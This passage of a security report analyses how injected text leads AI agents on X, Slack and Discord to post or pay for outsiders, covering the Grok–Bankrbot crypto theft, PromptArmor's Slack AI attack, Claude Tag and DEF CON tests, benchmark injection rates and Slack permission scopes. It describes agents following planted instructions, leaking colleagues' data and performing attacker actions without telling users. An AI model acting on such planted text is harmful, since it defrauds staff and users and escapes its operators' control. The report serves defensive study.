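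Every account of why Grok issued the transfer instruction depends on posts on X. The attacker deleted the most important one, the original message, so CryptoSlate could not examine it, and John writes that nobody ever recovered its exact text. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that carries news, cites Grok's own confirmation that it received the instruction in Morse code. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot asked about an event may simply repeat what other users have posted about it. Bankr's developer, 0xDeployer, is a better source, since he could presumably see the service's own logs. He also said that a prompt injection got Grok to issue the instruction, though he had an interest in an explanation that traced the problem to someone else's model.

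The number of later retellings adds little to the evidence. The AI Incident Database entry relies on two articles and describes almost every step as something that "reportedly" happened. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* has a summary labelled as AI-generated. Both are useful as indexes, but neither independently confirms the Morse code or the membership card.

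The dollar value is also an estimate. The blockchain records the number of tokens, and the reports converted it at different prices, getting values from $150,000 to about $210,000. BeInCrypto and John both give $174,000 at the time of the transfer. The attacker may have received less than any of these figures, because the tokens were sold almost at once and Cryptoast reports that the price collapsed.

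Most of the money seems to have come back. 0xDeployer said that 80% had been returned and that the holders of DRB would discuss what to do about the rest. AMBCrypto's *AI-linked wallet drained via prompt injection in Bankr exploit* gives a range of 80% to 88%, paid in other currencies, and adds that official statements had not fully verified this range. Some reports described the remaining 20% as an informal reward for finding a flaw. According to BeInCrypto, a group called the DRB Task Force rejected this and said that the attacker offered to return the 80% only after members of the community had found out who he was. On the group's account, the money was returned only because the attacker had been identified, which may not happen in another theft.

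#### Who controlled the wallet

The central error in Bankr's design was its rule for who controlled the wallet. In Bankr's explanation, 0xDeployer said that neither Bankr nor xAI's staff controlled it, and that whoever controlled Grok's X account did. This rule is reasonable for a human user, who chooses what to post, but Grok's account posts answers to anyone who tags it. Under Bankr's rule, anyone who could get Grok to produce a particular sentence effectively had the wallet owner's authority.

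An expert on agents, quoted by Cryptoast as Vadim, disputed part of this. He said Bankr had operational control of the wallet and executed whatever appeared in Grok's feed. Bankr may well be right that it did not hold the keys, but BeInCrypto reports that Bankr signed and broadcast the transfer, so its software could at least cause the wallet to pay, and Bankr could have refused. Vadim concluded that making language models smarter would not solve the problem, and that nobody should build a system that treats a model's text as permission to move money.

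0xDeployer said that an earlier version of Bankr's agent had a fixed rule to ignore replies from Grok, which was meant to stop one language model from passing injected instructions to another. Bankr left out this working defence during a routine rewrite of the agent, although it knew of the weakness and had already seen it used to drain fees from Grok's wallet.

After the theft, Bankr put a stricter block back on Grok's account. It also pointed users to optional controls, including a switch that stops Bankrbot from acting on replies on X and a way to limit which network addresses can use an account's key. These controls are sensible for a wallet with an attentive owner, but by Bankr's own account, nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet, so it is unclear who would have turned on the switch. Blocking such payments until someone enabled them would have protected the wallet without anyone's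 attention.

A limit on payments would also have worked whatever the attacker wrote. CryptoSlate recommends that ordinary code, outside the language model, check each payment against a list of approved recipients and a maximum amount. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) applies the same idea to insurance for agents. The operator registers the permitted recipients and amounts in advance, and a program compares each recorded payment with them, so the verdict doesn't depend on how anyone persuaded the agent. This check suits payments because the dangerous parts, the recipient and the amount, are separate fields that a program can read, whereas a false announcement in a chat channel has no such field.

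#### A second theft with a doubtful cause

Two weeks later, on 19 May 2026, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 of its users' wallets. It halted all transactions and promised to repay the losses. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) presents this as a repeat of the Grok attack, including the use of Morse code, and puts the loss at $170,000 or more.

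There are good reasons to doubt that explanation. It comes from Yu Xian, the founder of the security company SlowMist, whose post attributed it to a reply by Bankrbot. A bot's account of how its own service was robbed is no more reliable than Grok's account of the Morse code. Other evidence points to stolen keys. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that one victim, Austen Allred, saw no sign of a strange login and suspected that the attacker had obtained the private keys by another route. Bankr advised the victims to abandon the affected wallets, create new ones on a clean device, and check their computers for malicious software. This advice fits a theft of keys much better than a bot being persuaded to make a payment. The losses are also uncertain, since the $440,000 Yu Xian identified is the total held in addresses linked to the attacker.

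Until Bankr publishes a fuller account, the May breach should not count as a second precedent for steering a bot through its input. It does show that the right fix depends on the cause. Blocking Grok's account would not have protected those 14 users if the attacker used stolen keys, and replacing the keys would not have prevented further attacks through Grok's output.

### Why protecting the credential stops only some attacks

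In both groups of cases, the platform correctly showed which account had posted a message, but an outsider had chosen the content. Members of an NFT project's server saw a sale announced by the usual bot, and users of X saw a link posted by Grok. Bankrbot correctly verified that the payment request came from Grok's account, but treated that as proof that the account's owner wanted the payment. People in a workplace channel make a weaker version of the same inference when they act on an agent's post.

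The operators in these cases also mostly learned of the trouble from the posts themselves or from outsiders. Gawker reported Coca-Cola's tweets, and researchers told Slack and Moltbook about their exposed credentials. This isn't surprising, because operators usually let software post so that they don't have to read every message. A damaging post can also occur without an outsider's involvement. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, reports one that resulted from several agents sharing a computer.

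The two groups differ in which remedies work. Revoking a leaked credential shuts the thief out, and Slack's searches of GitHub, shorter-lived tokens and limits on network addresses reduce either the chance of a leak or how long a leaked credential is useful. These measures would have prevented or shortened most of the attacks through webhooks and exposed keys, but not cases like MEE6, where the attacker seems to have entered through a staff account and may never have needed to copy the bot's token.

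None of these measures would have changed the posts by Coca-Cola's program, Tay, the remoteli.io bot or Grok, because in each case the operator's own software held the credential, kept it secret and used it from the usual servers. If Microsoft had replaced Tay's credentials every hour, Tay would have posted the same things with the new ones. Monitoring for unusual logins would have found none. The operators could stop the posts only by switching the account off or by changing what the software read and what it could do in response, as Bankr did when it blocked Grok.

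An operator also has less warning of attacks through input. An attacker must find a token before stealing it, and a company can count its tokens and search for leaks. But an attacker can steer a public bot just by writing to it, as ordinary users do. A workplace agent is less exposed than Grok because fewer people can reach it, but the difference is smaller if the agent reads email, web pages or support tickets from outside. Researchers have steered workplace agents in tests, and PromptArmor did the same to Slack AI in 2024.

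## How injected text becomes a post by a workplace agent

A hypothetical company of 2,000 people has a help-desk agent on Slack. Customers and suppliers report problems through a web form, and the agent reads these tickets, looks for known faults and tells staff what it finds. It makes about 150 posts a day. Of these, 140 are replies in a help channel with 40 members, and 10 go elsewhere, such as to an all-staff channel when a service is down. IT staff may use the agent to make announcements and any employee may ask it questions, but customers have no authority over what it posts.

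Now suppose that an outsider submits a ticket describing a believable fault, with some extra text meant to make the agent tell all staff to sign in again at a certain web page. The outsider has no Slack account and no token. The attack succeeds only if five conditions hold:

1. The outsider can put text somewhere the agent reads.
2. Some legitimate task leads the agent to read it.
3. The model follows the text, choosing the channel and the message that the outsider wanted.
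4. The agent's token is valid and allows it to post in that channel.
5. Staff believe the post and act on it before anyone corrects it.

The chance of harm is the product of five probabilities, each assuming the earlier conditions hold. Halving any one halves the risk, and the company can stop this attack entirely by reducing one to zero. Published tests mostly measure the third, probably because researchers can run such tests thousands of times without involving real employees.

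### How outside text reaches the agent

The help-desk agent meets the first two conditions by design, because the web form takes text from strangers and the agent opens every ticket. Other workplace agents read emails, shared documents, web pages or code, and an outsider can often write to at least one of these. But if an agent finds its material by searching, the attacker also has to write something the search will return.

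In PromptArmor's 2024 attack on Slack AI, the attacker created a public channel that nobody else had joined and posted a message there containing words that a colleague was likely to search for. Slack AI searched every public channel, including ones the colleague had never opened, so it retrieved the attacker's message along with the colleague's own. In the version that stole private data, the colleague would have had trouble working out what had happened, because Slack AI's answer cited only the colleague's private channel. In the phishing version, the answer did cite the attacker's message.

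PromptArmor reported the flaw to Slack on 14 August 2024. Five days later, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that members are meant to be able to search public channels. Slack was right about search, but PromptArmor's complaint was that Slack AI followed instructions in the search results. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. In a statement on 21 August, Slack (2024) said that the attack required an account in the same workspace and worked only "under very limited and specific circumstances". It also said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data, but did not explain what the patch changed.

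This attack required an account, which the customers in the help-desk example would not have had. However, Slack AI began reading uploaded files on the day PromptArmor made its report. PromptArmor had not tested whether a document could carry the same attack, but thought it highly likely. If so, an outsider would only need an employee to upload the document.

### What sets the agent to work

An agent reads a ticket when an invoker starts it. The invoker may be an employee who asks for a summary, or just the arrival of the ticket. The invoker usually didn't write the ticket, so a rule about who may start the agent doesn't limit whose text it reads.

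The best documented example is Claude Tag, which puts Claude, Anthropic's language model, into Slack channels. Fortune (2026) reported its launch as a research preview in June. An employee types @Claude with a request, and Claude works on it under its own service accounts and replies in a thread. According to Anthropic's documentation, anyone in the channel can start a task this way or redirect a running one by replying in its thread.

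Researchers and Anthropic disagree about whether software can also set Claude Tag to work. When a person mentions an account on Slack, the message normally contains a coded reference to that account rather than the typed characters "@Claude". In July 2026 the security start-up Tego AI announced that the typed characters were enough to trigger Claude Tag. If so, any bot, webhook or automated feed that copies outside text into a channel could trigger it. *Tego AI Finds Claude Tag Slack Integration Can Trigger Unauthorized Enterprise Actions* (2026), a Tego press release carried by CPO Magazine, describes a demonstration in which messages from a bot got Claude Tag to retrieve internal information, publish it in Slack and then delete the original.

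Anthropic classified Tego's submission as informative and disputed that either typed text or bots' messages start a session under the default settings. Pluto Security, a security company that analyzed Claude Tag in its own workspace the same month, agreed with Anthropic on this point. It observed that Claude Tag ignores messages with Slack's bot mark and responds only to requests that a person typed.

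Two of the three accounts agree, which is reasonable evidence about the default settings, although Pluto mentions the point only in passing. Tego may have used different settings. Its press release does not specify them and refers readers to a full report for the evidence. A company can check its own workspace by having a webhook post a harmless request containing "@Claude" in a test channel. Even if Anthropic is right, the second condition is still met whenever an employee asks Claude to summarise a planted ticket.

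#### Agents that read without being asked

Claude Tag can also post updates and follow up on forgotten threads without anyone tagging it, which Fortune calls "ambient" behaviour. To do this, it has to read what people write to each other.

Claude now reads more than it did at launch. According to Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (August 2026), a small classifier used to decide from each new message alone whether Claude should act. Anthropic removed the classifier. Claude itself now considers messages from across the channel, its memory and any standing instructions, then replies, starts a longer piece of work, adds the message to work already under way, or stays silent. By Anthropic's own grading, this made Claude roughly 30% better at judging when to speak.

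The change makes the second condition easier to meet. If an agent works only when someone tags it, planted text has no effect until an employee asks about the thread or document that contains it. An agent that follows the whole channel may read the text moments after it arrives, and the same model that reads it can post. In Anthropic's own example, two engineers' messages call for no action separately, but Claude starts an investigation when it reads them together. A security filter that checks messages one at a time could miss planted text split across messages in a similar way.

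Pluto found that unprompted replies were unavailable in channels with guests and in channels shared with other organisations, which keeps out most text that outsiders post directly. But an employee can still expose the agent to outside text by pasting a customer's email into an internal channel. Any member can switch the feature off for a channel. It is unclear from the August announcement whether the "all messages" that Claude now looks at include those from other bots, such as a feed of new tickets. Pluto ran its tests before this change.

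### False facts in memory

An outsider's text may also reach the agent through notes it saved earlier. Claude Tag keeps notes for each channel and for the whole workspace. It can save workspace notes from a public channel but not from a private one, and it reads them in every channel.

Pluto tested this by having one user ask Claude to save a harmless made-up fact in a public channel. Claude told the user that the note would be available in "this channel", so the user could easily have thought nobody elsewhere would see it. A second user, who had never been in that channel, asked about the fact in another public channel and received it word for word. Claude also volunteered the fact in response to a later question that didn't mention it. A fact saved in a private channel did not surface in a public one.

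This matters for the third condition because a false fact, like the wrong payroll number described earlier, contains no instruction for the model to refuse. The model only has to repeat it. Claude refused to save something presented as an access code, then saved it once Pluto described it as not sensitive, but a wrong telephone number would look harmless from the start.

Pluto's result demonstrates a route only for an insider, because a member of the workspace asked for the fact to be saved. It doesn't show that text in a customer's ticket could get into the notes without anyone asking. Claude's answer to the second user also included a link to the original message, which a careful reader could have followed.

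### Tests on working agents

The closest public precedent for the help-desk attack comes from a poster at DEF CON 34, a 2026 hacking conference. *Confused Deputies in Slack*, by Beede of Life360, a company that makes a family location-sharing app, reports a month of attacks on two agents in everyday use, an IT and security assistant called Saturday and a developers' assistant called DevBot. In the finding most serious for this report, the testers tricked an agent into posting a phishing message, with its formatting intact, in an all-staff Slack channel.

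The testers also got agents to use service accounts with more permissions than the person asking had, and to reveal part of a service account's credentials. In threads with several users, the agent disclosed employees' Gmail and Zoom data to their colleagues. It apparently lost track of whose data belonged in which reply, which can happen without an outsider's involvement.

One successful post shows that injected text can reach an all-staff channel through an agent that a company actually uses, but it is little evidence of how often this would happen. Beede's abstract does not include the model, the number of attempts, or whether the phishing text came from planted material or from a tester who asked for it directly. If a tester asked for it, the test would be closer to an insider misusing the agent than to an attack through a customer's ticket.

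In Pluto's tests, by contrast, Claude Tag refused every planted instruction. The researchers put the instructions in Slack messages, tickets, and GitHub issues and documents, then made a neutral request, such as asking for a summary. Some instructions were blunt, while others were written to look like a teammate's request or a team convention. Claude usually pointed out that the text had not come from the person asking. It also refused an instruction in a ticket to set up a recurring job.

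Two of these tests bear directly on posting. In one, Pluto's researchers added a standing instruction for the channel, telling Claude to treat any directions inside pasted tickets as already authorised. Claude followed the harmless part of the instruction but refused the directions in the ticket. In the other, they put instructions in a configuration file that Claude loads automatically when it opens a code repository and trusts more than an ordinary document. Claude followed the instruction to put a tag in front of summaries, but not the instructions to post to a channel or to sign off as the engineer on call.

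Claude Tag doesn't rely only on the model's judgement. When it fetches a channel's history, its software puts a notice before the messages telling the model to treat them as data, not instructions. This is the kind of marker described earlier, and it doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore planted instructions. Pluto says its own results are no guarantee either, because the set of planted texts was small and the model can respond differently to the same text on another day. It advises adopters to assume that some planted text will eventually get through. Pluto sells security software for AI at work, so it has an interest in giving that advice, but the advice is sound.

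Agents on GitHub have also posted planted text under their own names. In *I'll just call you*, another DEF CON 34 poster, Lisichkin describes agents that sorted incoming issues and code changes in one of Google's public repositories. An attacker could write something in the repository that made an agent post the attacker's text as its own comment. The Grok and Bankrbot theft is a good reason to take this more seriously than Lisichkin did at first, when it looked "almost boring", because other software may treat a comment from a trusted account as an instruction.

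In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested Discord agents that had far more freedom. They connected six agents to two Discord servers, gave them email accounts and memory, and had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break them. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6, and each had a designated owner. The eleven failures they document include agents following instructions from people other than their owner, an agent being deceived by someone posing as its owner, and agents passing libellous claims to one another. They also discuss attacks that failed, including a prompt injection broadcast to the agents.

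Their study has no success rates because it was designed to find single examples of failure. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions, permissions that no sensible company would give a help-desk agent. The failures over ownership are still relevant because a stranger could cause them just by asking, without any hidden text. Shapira and colleagues warn that "displayed identity should not be conflated with verified authority", which applies to agents reading messages as well as to people reading agents' posts.

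### AgentDojo's Slack tasks

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, lets researchers estimate how often a model follows planted text by running many attempts under the same conditions. It has four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and Slack. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) explains that each run pairs a legitimate user request with an attacker's goal. The agent works on the request with simulated tools, one of which returns text containing the attacker's instruction. A program then checks the agent's tool calls and the state of the simulated system to determine whether the attacker's goal was met.

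The 949 pairs include 105 for Slack, according to *SecOPD* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a method of training models to resist injection. The benchmark scores the user's request and the attacker's goal separately, so an agent can succeed at both. This is probably the most dangerous outcome in an office, because the employee gets the summary they asked for and has no reason to look further.

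The highest recent success rates come from *Will the User Ever Know?* (August 2026). Its attack succeeded in 76% to 100% of Slack runs on four models with no added defence. In 40% to 90% of the Slack runs, the agent carried out the attacker's action without mentioning it in its final response to the user. The attack succeeded less often in the office workspace, where tasks take more steps and give the agent more chances to pass over the planted text. The Slack tasks are short and direct. A help-desk agent that reads a ticket and posts a reply also has a short task, so the Slack figures may be more relevant to it.

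Other models resist injected text much better. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro in all the settings tested. A filter called PIGuard reduced this to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, which few companies would accept. An attack that adapted to the filter then raised the success rate to 8.2%, higher than the standard attack had achieved with no filter.

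*AutoDojo* also found that attacks succeed more often when the user leaves more for the agent to decide. In the banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on the most open requests and 13.9% of the time on requests that specified everything. No Slack task specifies everything, which may help explain the high success rates there. For the help-desk company, this suggests that "deal with this ticket" is a riskier request than "tell me which printer this ticket is about".

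An attack success rate of zero can also mislead. *Render Before Reading* (2026) found no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default instructions, but the agent was often putting off financial actions because the request lacked some detail. The researchers therefore told it that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. Because inaction protects an agent from injection, a company that later tells its agent to stop asking questions may unknowingly remove some of that protection.

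These results vary widely because they come from different combinations of models, attacks and defences, and none of them is a rate for Slack agents in general. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful once the agent has taken the attacker's action, so it doesn't measure whether anyone would believe the resulting message.

### Injection rates in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the document reporting its tests of the model, includes a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, software tools and screen control. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives the success rate against Opus 5 as 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15 attempts. The table combines figures from that article with those in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

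| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

Anthropic published this comparison, and its own models performed best, so an independent replication would be useful. If the figures are right, the choice of model can change an attacker's chance of success about tenfold.

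Which model resists injected text better depends on the test. Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, but when the agent used a web browser without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 3.7% against Opus 5. With safeguards that scan what the model reads and block dangerous actions before they take effect, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the result would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

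Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic has since released two more models, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the rates in the table describe an older generation.

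Given these rates, Pluto's clean result is what one would expect even from a model that attackers can sometimes beat. Claude Tag ran on Opus 4.8 at the time, and a 5.5% chance of success within 15 attempts works out to a little under 0.4% per attempt, if the attempts are independent. At that rate, a tester who made 30 attempts would have about a 90% chance of seeing them all fail.

### Why a low rate can still matter

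If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the help-desk agent runs on a model with Opus 5's rate of 0.2% per attempt and outsiders send it one planted ticket every day, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.998³⁶⁵, or about 52%.

The formula assumes that the rate stays the same all year and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the failure of one ticket doesn't change the chance that the next will succeed. Independence is doubtful because a model that resists one planted ticket will probably resist others like it. Repeated failures are therefore some evidence that the attacker's approach won't work at all.

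The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates against that older model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent, the rate would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. For Opus 5, the same formula predicts 3.0% after 15 attempts, compared with the 2.0% reported. Because the formula was too high in all three cases, the true figure for the help-desk agent's year may be well under 52%.

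An attacker who learns from failures could raise the success rate again. The outsider in this example can't see the company's Slack, but can see whether anyone visits the web page in the planted message, which may be enough to tell which version worked. But Gray Swan's benchmark consists of strong attacks, and most people who attempt an attack through a support form will write weaker ones.

Attackers can also spread their attempts over many companies. If someone sends one planted ticket to each of 500 companies whose agents have the same 0.2% rate, the average number of successes is 500 × 0.002, which is 1. The average is the same if the attempts are closely linked, but the attacker will then usually fail everywhere and occasionally succeed at many companies at once. A single company may reasonably regard its own risk as small while the attack is still worthwhile for the sender.

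The 0.2% applies to attacks, so multiplying it by the agent's 150 posts a day would be wrong, because nearly all of those posts have nothing to do with an attack.

### From a tool call to a believed post

Once the model has produced the tool call, only Slack's usual checks can block the post. The help-desk agent's token works in the all-staff channel because the agent sometimes has to announce outages to everyone, so the outsider's message passes those checks.

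The model's choice of channel determines how many people the message can reach. A planted reply in the help channel has up to 40 readers, who are used to the agent and may know enough about IT to be suspicious. The all-staff channel has up to 2,000 readers, most of whom see the agent only when something is wrong. In a study by Bethany and colleagues, 8.4% of university employees who received a simulated phishing email from an organisational address clicked the link. At that rate, about 168 of the 2,000 would click. This is a rough estimate, because the study used email and a different topic, and many employees would not open the channel that day. A colleague's warning within a few minutes could also greatly reduce the number.

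Some products give readers a little more information about a message's origin than the sender label does. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Tag posts outside the conversation where someone asked for its help, a line under the message shows where it came from. If the request came from a thread, the line links to that thread and includes "on behalf of" followed by the name of whoever last addressed Claude there.

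The link would help a sceptical reader, who could open the thread and find that nobody had asked for an announcement. But the name could mislead readers. If an employee asks Claude to summarise a ticket and injected text in the ticket causes Claude to post in another channel, the line will name the employee. Readers would then see a message from the company's usual agent, apparently sent for a colleague they know, who may not know about it.

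## Limiting where an agent can post: scoped tokens and separate identities

The planted announcement in the help-desk example could reach 2,000 people because the agent's token let it post in the all-staff channel. The company decides what the token permits, which channels accept the agent's posts, and whether the agent acts under its own accounts or a person's. It can't control what strangers write in tickets, and it can only partly control how often the model follows planted text.

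### What each posting permission allows

Slack splits the ability to post across several permissions, and their names don't reliably show what removing each one prevents. The table follows Slack's current documentation for an app with a bot token.

| Permission | What it lets the agent do | What removing it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `chat:write` | Post in channels it belongs to and message individual members | Ordinary posts and direct messages, though a file upload may still carry text |
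| `chat:write.public` | Post in public channels it hasn't joined | Posts in a public channel until the agent becomes a member |
| `im:write` | Open a one-to-one direct message | Very little, because `chat:write` can open one too |
| `mpim:write` | Start a group direct message | New group conversations, but not posts in existing ones |
| `files:write` | Upload files with an introductory message, and delete files | File posts and the text that comes with them |
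| Incoming webhook | Post in the one channel chosen at installation | All posts through that address |

An administrator can't stop a Slack agent from sending direct messages just by removing `im:write`. An app with `chat:write` can message someone by putting that person's ID in the field that normally holds a channel's ID, and Slack opens the conversation if none exists. An agent that belongs to a single channel may therefore still be able to message every employee individually. Slack's limit of several hundred messages a minute wouldn't do much to prevent this. At 300 a minute, software could message 2,000 people in under seven minutes, although a model making one tool call at a time would be slower.

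The more reliable fix is to set the destination in the posting tool's code, so that the model supplies only the text. If the model can fill in the destination, it can enter a person's ID and send them a direct message. Slack also lists an error for apps whose Messages tab is disabled, so disabling it may block direct messages too, but a company should test this before relying on it.

Group conversations do need a further permission, according to Slack's *mpim:write scope*. Slack's *conversations.open method* accepts up to eight people in one request.

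An agent can also post text by uploading a file. Slack's *Working with files* explains that an app with `files:write` can add a message introducing the file. The upload instructions don't require `chat:write`, so an agent without that scope could apparently still post an announcement this way. According to Slack's *files.completeUploadExternal method*, one request can share a file with up to 100 channels, although the app must be a member of the channel it specifies. A company that checks only ordinary messages would miss text posted with files.

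`chat:write.public` is probably the permission that most affects an agent's audience. Slack's *chat:write.public scope* defines it as permission to post in channels where the app isn't a member. Salesforce, which owns Slack, says in *Permission Scopes* that bots can post only in channels where they are members, but that is true only of apps without `chat:write.public`. Removing the permission may achieve little if the agent also holds `channels:join`, which lets an app add itself to a public channel.

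Some apps do need to post widely. *Slack permissions*, from the outage-management software company incident.io, lists 29 permissions that its app requires at installation. They include posting in public channels the app hasn't joined, uploading files, creating channels and changing the app's displayed name. The company gives a reason for each and says that it requests the minimum it needs. This may well be true, since announcing outages is part of the app's job, but the minimum can still be a lot of permissions. Atlassian's *Slack apps scopes reference* is more useful to cautious customers because it shows which features of Jira and Confluence, two of Atlassian's products, depend on each permission. An administrator can therefore see which features would be affected by removing one.

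An incoming webhook is the narrowest way to post, although software can also use it to reply in a thread by supplying the original message's timestamp. A company could give its agent a read-only Slack token and a webhook that posts in one channel, so the agent would have no general permission to post.

### Channel restrictions and approval of apps

Administrators can also restrict the channel. Slack rejects an app's posts in a read-only channel, and it rejects an app's new top-level messages in a channel that allows only replies in threads. If a company restricts posting in its #general channel, a webhook works there only if its creator is allowed to post. These settings can protect the all-staff channel even if someone later gives the agent `chat:write.public` or adds it to the channel by mistake.

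Thread replies usually attract less attention than new messages, but an app can set an option that also shows its reply to the whole channel. Developers should set both this option and the destination in the posting tool so that the agent can't change either.

A company can require approval before anyone installs an app. Slack's *Security recommendations for approving apps* describes lists of approved and restricted apps, which members can see in Slack's marketplace. If a developer has marked some permissions as optional, the administrator can choose which of those to allow, but must accept all the required ones or refuse the app.

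How much approval helps depends on what the reviewer asks. In a sample policy, Slack lists `chat:write` among the low-risk permissions that an app may always have, while permission to read a channel's history needs review. Slack also lets administrators set rules that approve low-risk apps automatically. For an agent, permission to post may be riskier than permission to read, though Slack's ranking makes sense if the main worry is that an app will leak messages. A help-desk agent that gets its text from a web form might ask Slack only for `chat:write`, and an automatic rule would then approve it without anyone checking who writes that text.

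Nobody can answer that question from Slack's list of permissions, because the form is outside Slack. A better policy would require a person to review every agent and its developer to list each source of outside text.

### Expiring tokens and permitted addresses

Slack tokens never expire by default. Slack's *Using token rotation* explains that with rotation turned on, a token expires after 12 hours. To get a new one, the app sends its ID, its secret and a refresh token, which is a separate secret that works only once. A thief who copied only the ordinary token could use it for at most 12 hours.

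A thief who took all of these secrets could keep renewing the token. But each refresh token works only once, so the real app's next renewal should then fail, which would give the company some warning. Renewing a token doesn't immediately cancel the old one, so a company that discovers a theft should revoke the stolen token rather than just request a new one.

Twelve hours is still enough time to post a phishing link. Rotation is more useful against forgotten leaks, like the tokens that Detectify found on GitHub, because a token in old public code would have expired long before most people came across it. The main risk to the company is that its agent will stop working if the renewal code fails. Slack doesn't let an app turn rotation off once it's on, so developers should test it first.

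A company can also list up to ten IP addresses, or ranges of addresses, from which an app's tokens work. A copied token then fails on the thief's own computer, even if it hasn't expired. This protection is weaker if the list includes a range shared with other customers of the same cloud provider. It also doesn't cover incoming webhooks, so a leaked webhook URL works from anywhere.

Neither measure would affect the planted ticket, any more than new credentials would have changed what Tay posted.

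### Confining the help-desk agent

Suppose the company removes `chat:write.public`, keeps the agent out of every channel except the help channel, and hard-codes the destination in its posting tool. A post from a hijacked agent can then reach 40 people instead of 2,000. At the 8.4% click rate from the university phishing study, about three people would click the link instead of 168.

Limiting where the agent can post may reduce the harm by less than it reduces the audience. If the 40 members include IT staff, a stolen login from one of them may give access to far more systems than an ordinary employee's would. Members may also forward the post to colleagues, who may trust it more because a person appears to vouch for it as well as the agent.

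The company would lose the ten posts a day that the agent makes elsewhere, about 7% of the total. An IT employee could send these by hand, but this would be slow if a service failed at night. I think a separate bot account for outages would be better. That bot could post in the all-staff channel but would read only the company's monitoring data. The agent that reads tickets would post only in the help channel. Strangers then couldn't write directly to the account that can post to all staff. The separation would fail if the outage bot also took requests from the help channel, as Bankrbot took them from Grok.

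Scopes limit where and how an agent can post, but they don't ensure that what it posts is legitimate. Slack's security guide describes an attack in which a malicious message gets an agent to collect recent messages and post them inside a link. A link preview can then carry the data out of a channel the agent was allowed to use, without anyone stealing a token or the agent exceeding its permissions. The outsider's instruction to sign in again could likewise appear in the help channel among the agent's 140 daily replies.

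### Acting as itself or as a person

So far the help-desk agent has had its own account. With delegated identity, it would use the requester's account instead. The best argument for this is that nobody can get anything through the agent that they couldn't get themselves. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026) gives the example of Slack's GitHub app, which uses each person's GitHub token and so can access only the code that person can access. The Slack apps for Jira and Asana work the same way.

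This would have solved Hardy's original problem. If Tymshare's compiler had written the debugging output with only the customer's permissions, the operating system would have blocked it from overwriting the billing file.

Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives two reasons for preferring agent identity in shared channels. First, agents increasingly work without supervision, on a schedule or in response to an event, after the person who asked has logged off. Second, several people may direct the same task. If three engineers and a product manager are fixing a fault together, no one person's permissions are obviously the right ones to use. A separate identity also makes the agent easier to shut down, because the company can revoke that identity's access instead of searching dozens of employees' accounts.

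These are good reasons to give an agent its own accounts, but weaker reasons to ignore who made a request. An agent that posts under its own name can still check whether the person asking for an announcement is allowed to request it. Slack advises developers to have an app verify that a user is authorised before it acts.

I think the case for giving an agent its own identity is considerably stronger for posting, because a post made under delegated identity appears under a colleague's name. In the university phishing study, emails that seemed to come from a supervisor drew more clicks than emails that seemed to come from the organisation, though the topic of the supervisor emails may have contributed.

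An administrator can easily miss this choice when approving an app. Slack's *chat:write scope* says that `chat:write` has replaced the separate permissions for posting as a user and as a bot, so the administrator has to check the type of token to tell which applies.

#### Mitiga's demonstration

*007*, by the security company Mitiga (last updated November 2026), shows what can happen when an agent posts from a person's account. The researchers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to an employee's Slack account. In an early test, Claude treated a message from another employee as an instruction and forwarded the link in it to a manager.

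They then wrote a malicious "skill", a set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. It looked like an ordinary guide to evaluating products. When the user asked for research on whether to buy a company, the agent did some of the research but also used the user's account to send five colleagues a phishing link that looked like a document related to the task.

The attack depended on the user installing the skill. Mitiga thinks the attack is most realistic where people approve an agent's actions by reflex or have turned approval off. Mitiga doesn't report how many attempts failed, and it sells a product for detecting such attacks. Still, the demonstration used a real agent and a real Slack account, and a colleague who received the link would have had good reason to think the user sent it.

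Mitiga recommends connecting the agent through a dedicated app with only the permissions it needs, and says this "immediately resolves" the problem. I think this is too optimistic. The phishing message would appear under the app's name instead of an employee's, and the company could restrict where the app posts. But the same skill could still get the agent to send the link anywhere the app was allowed to post, including to individuals if the app had an unrestricted `chat:write` permission.

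### Claude Tag's access model

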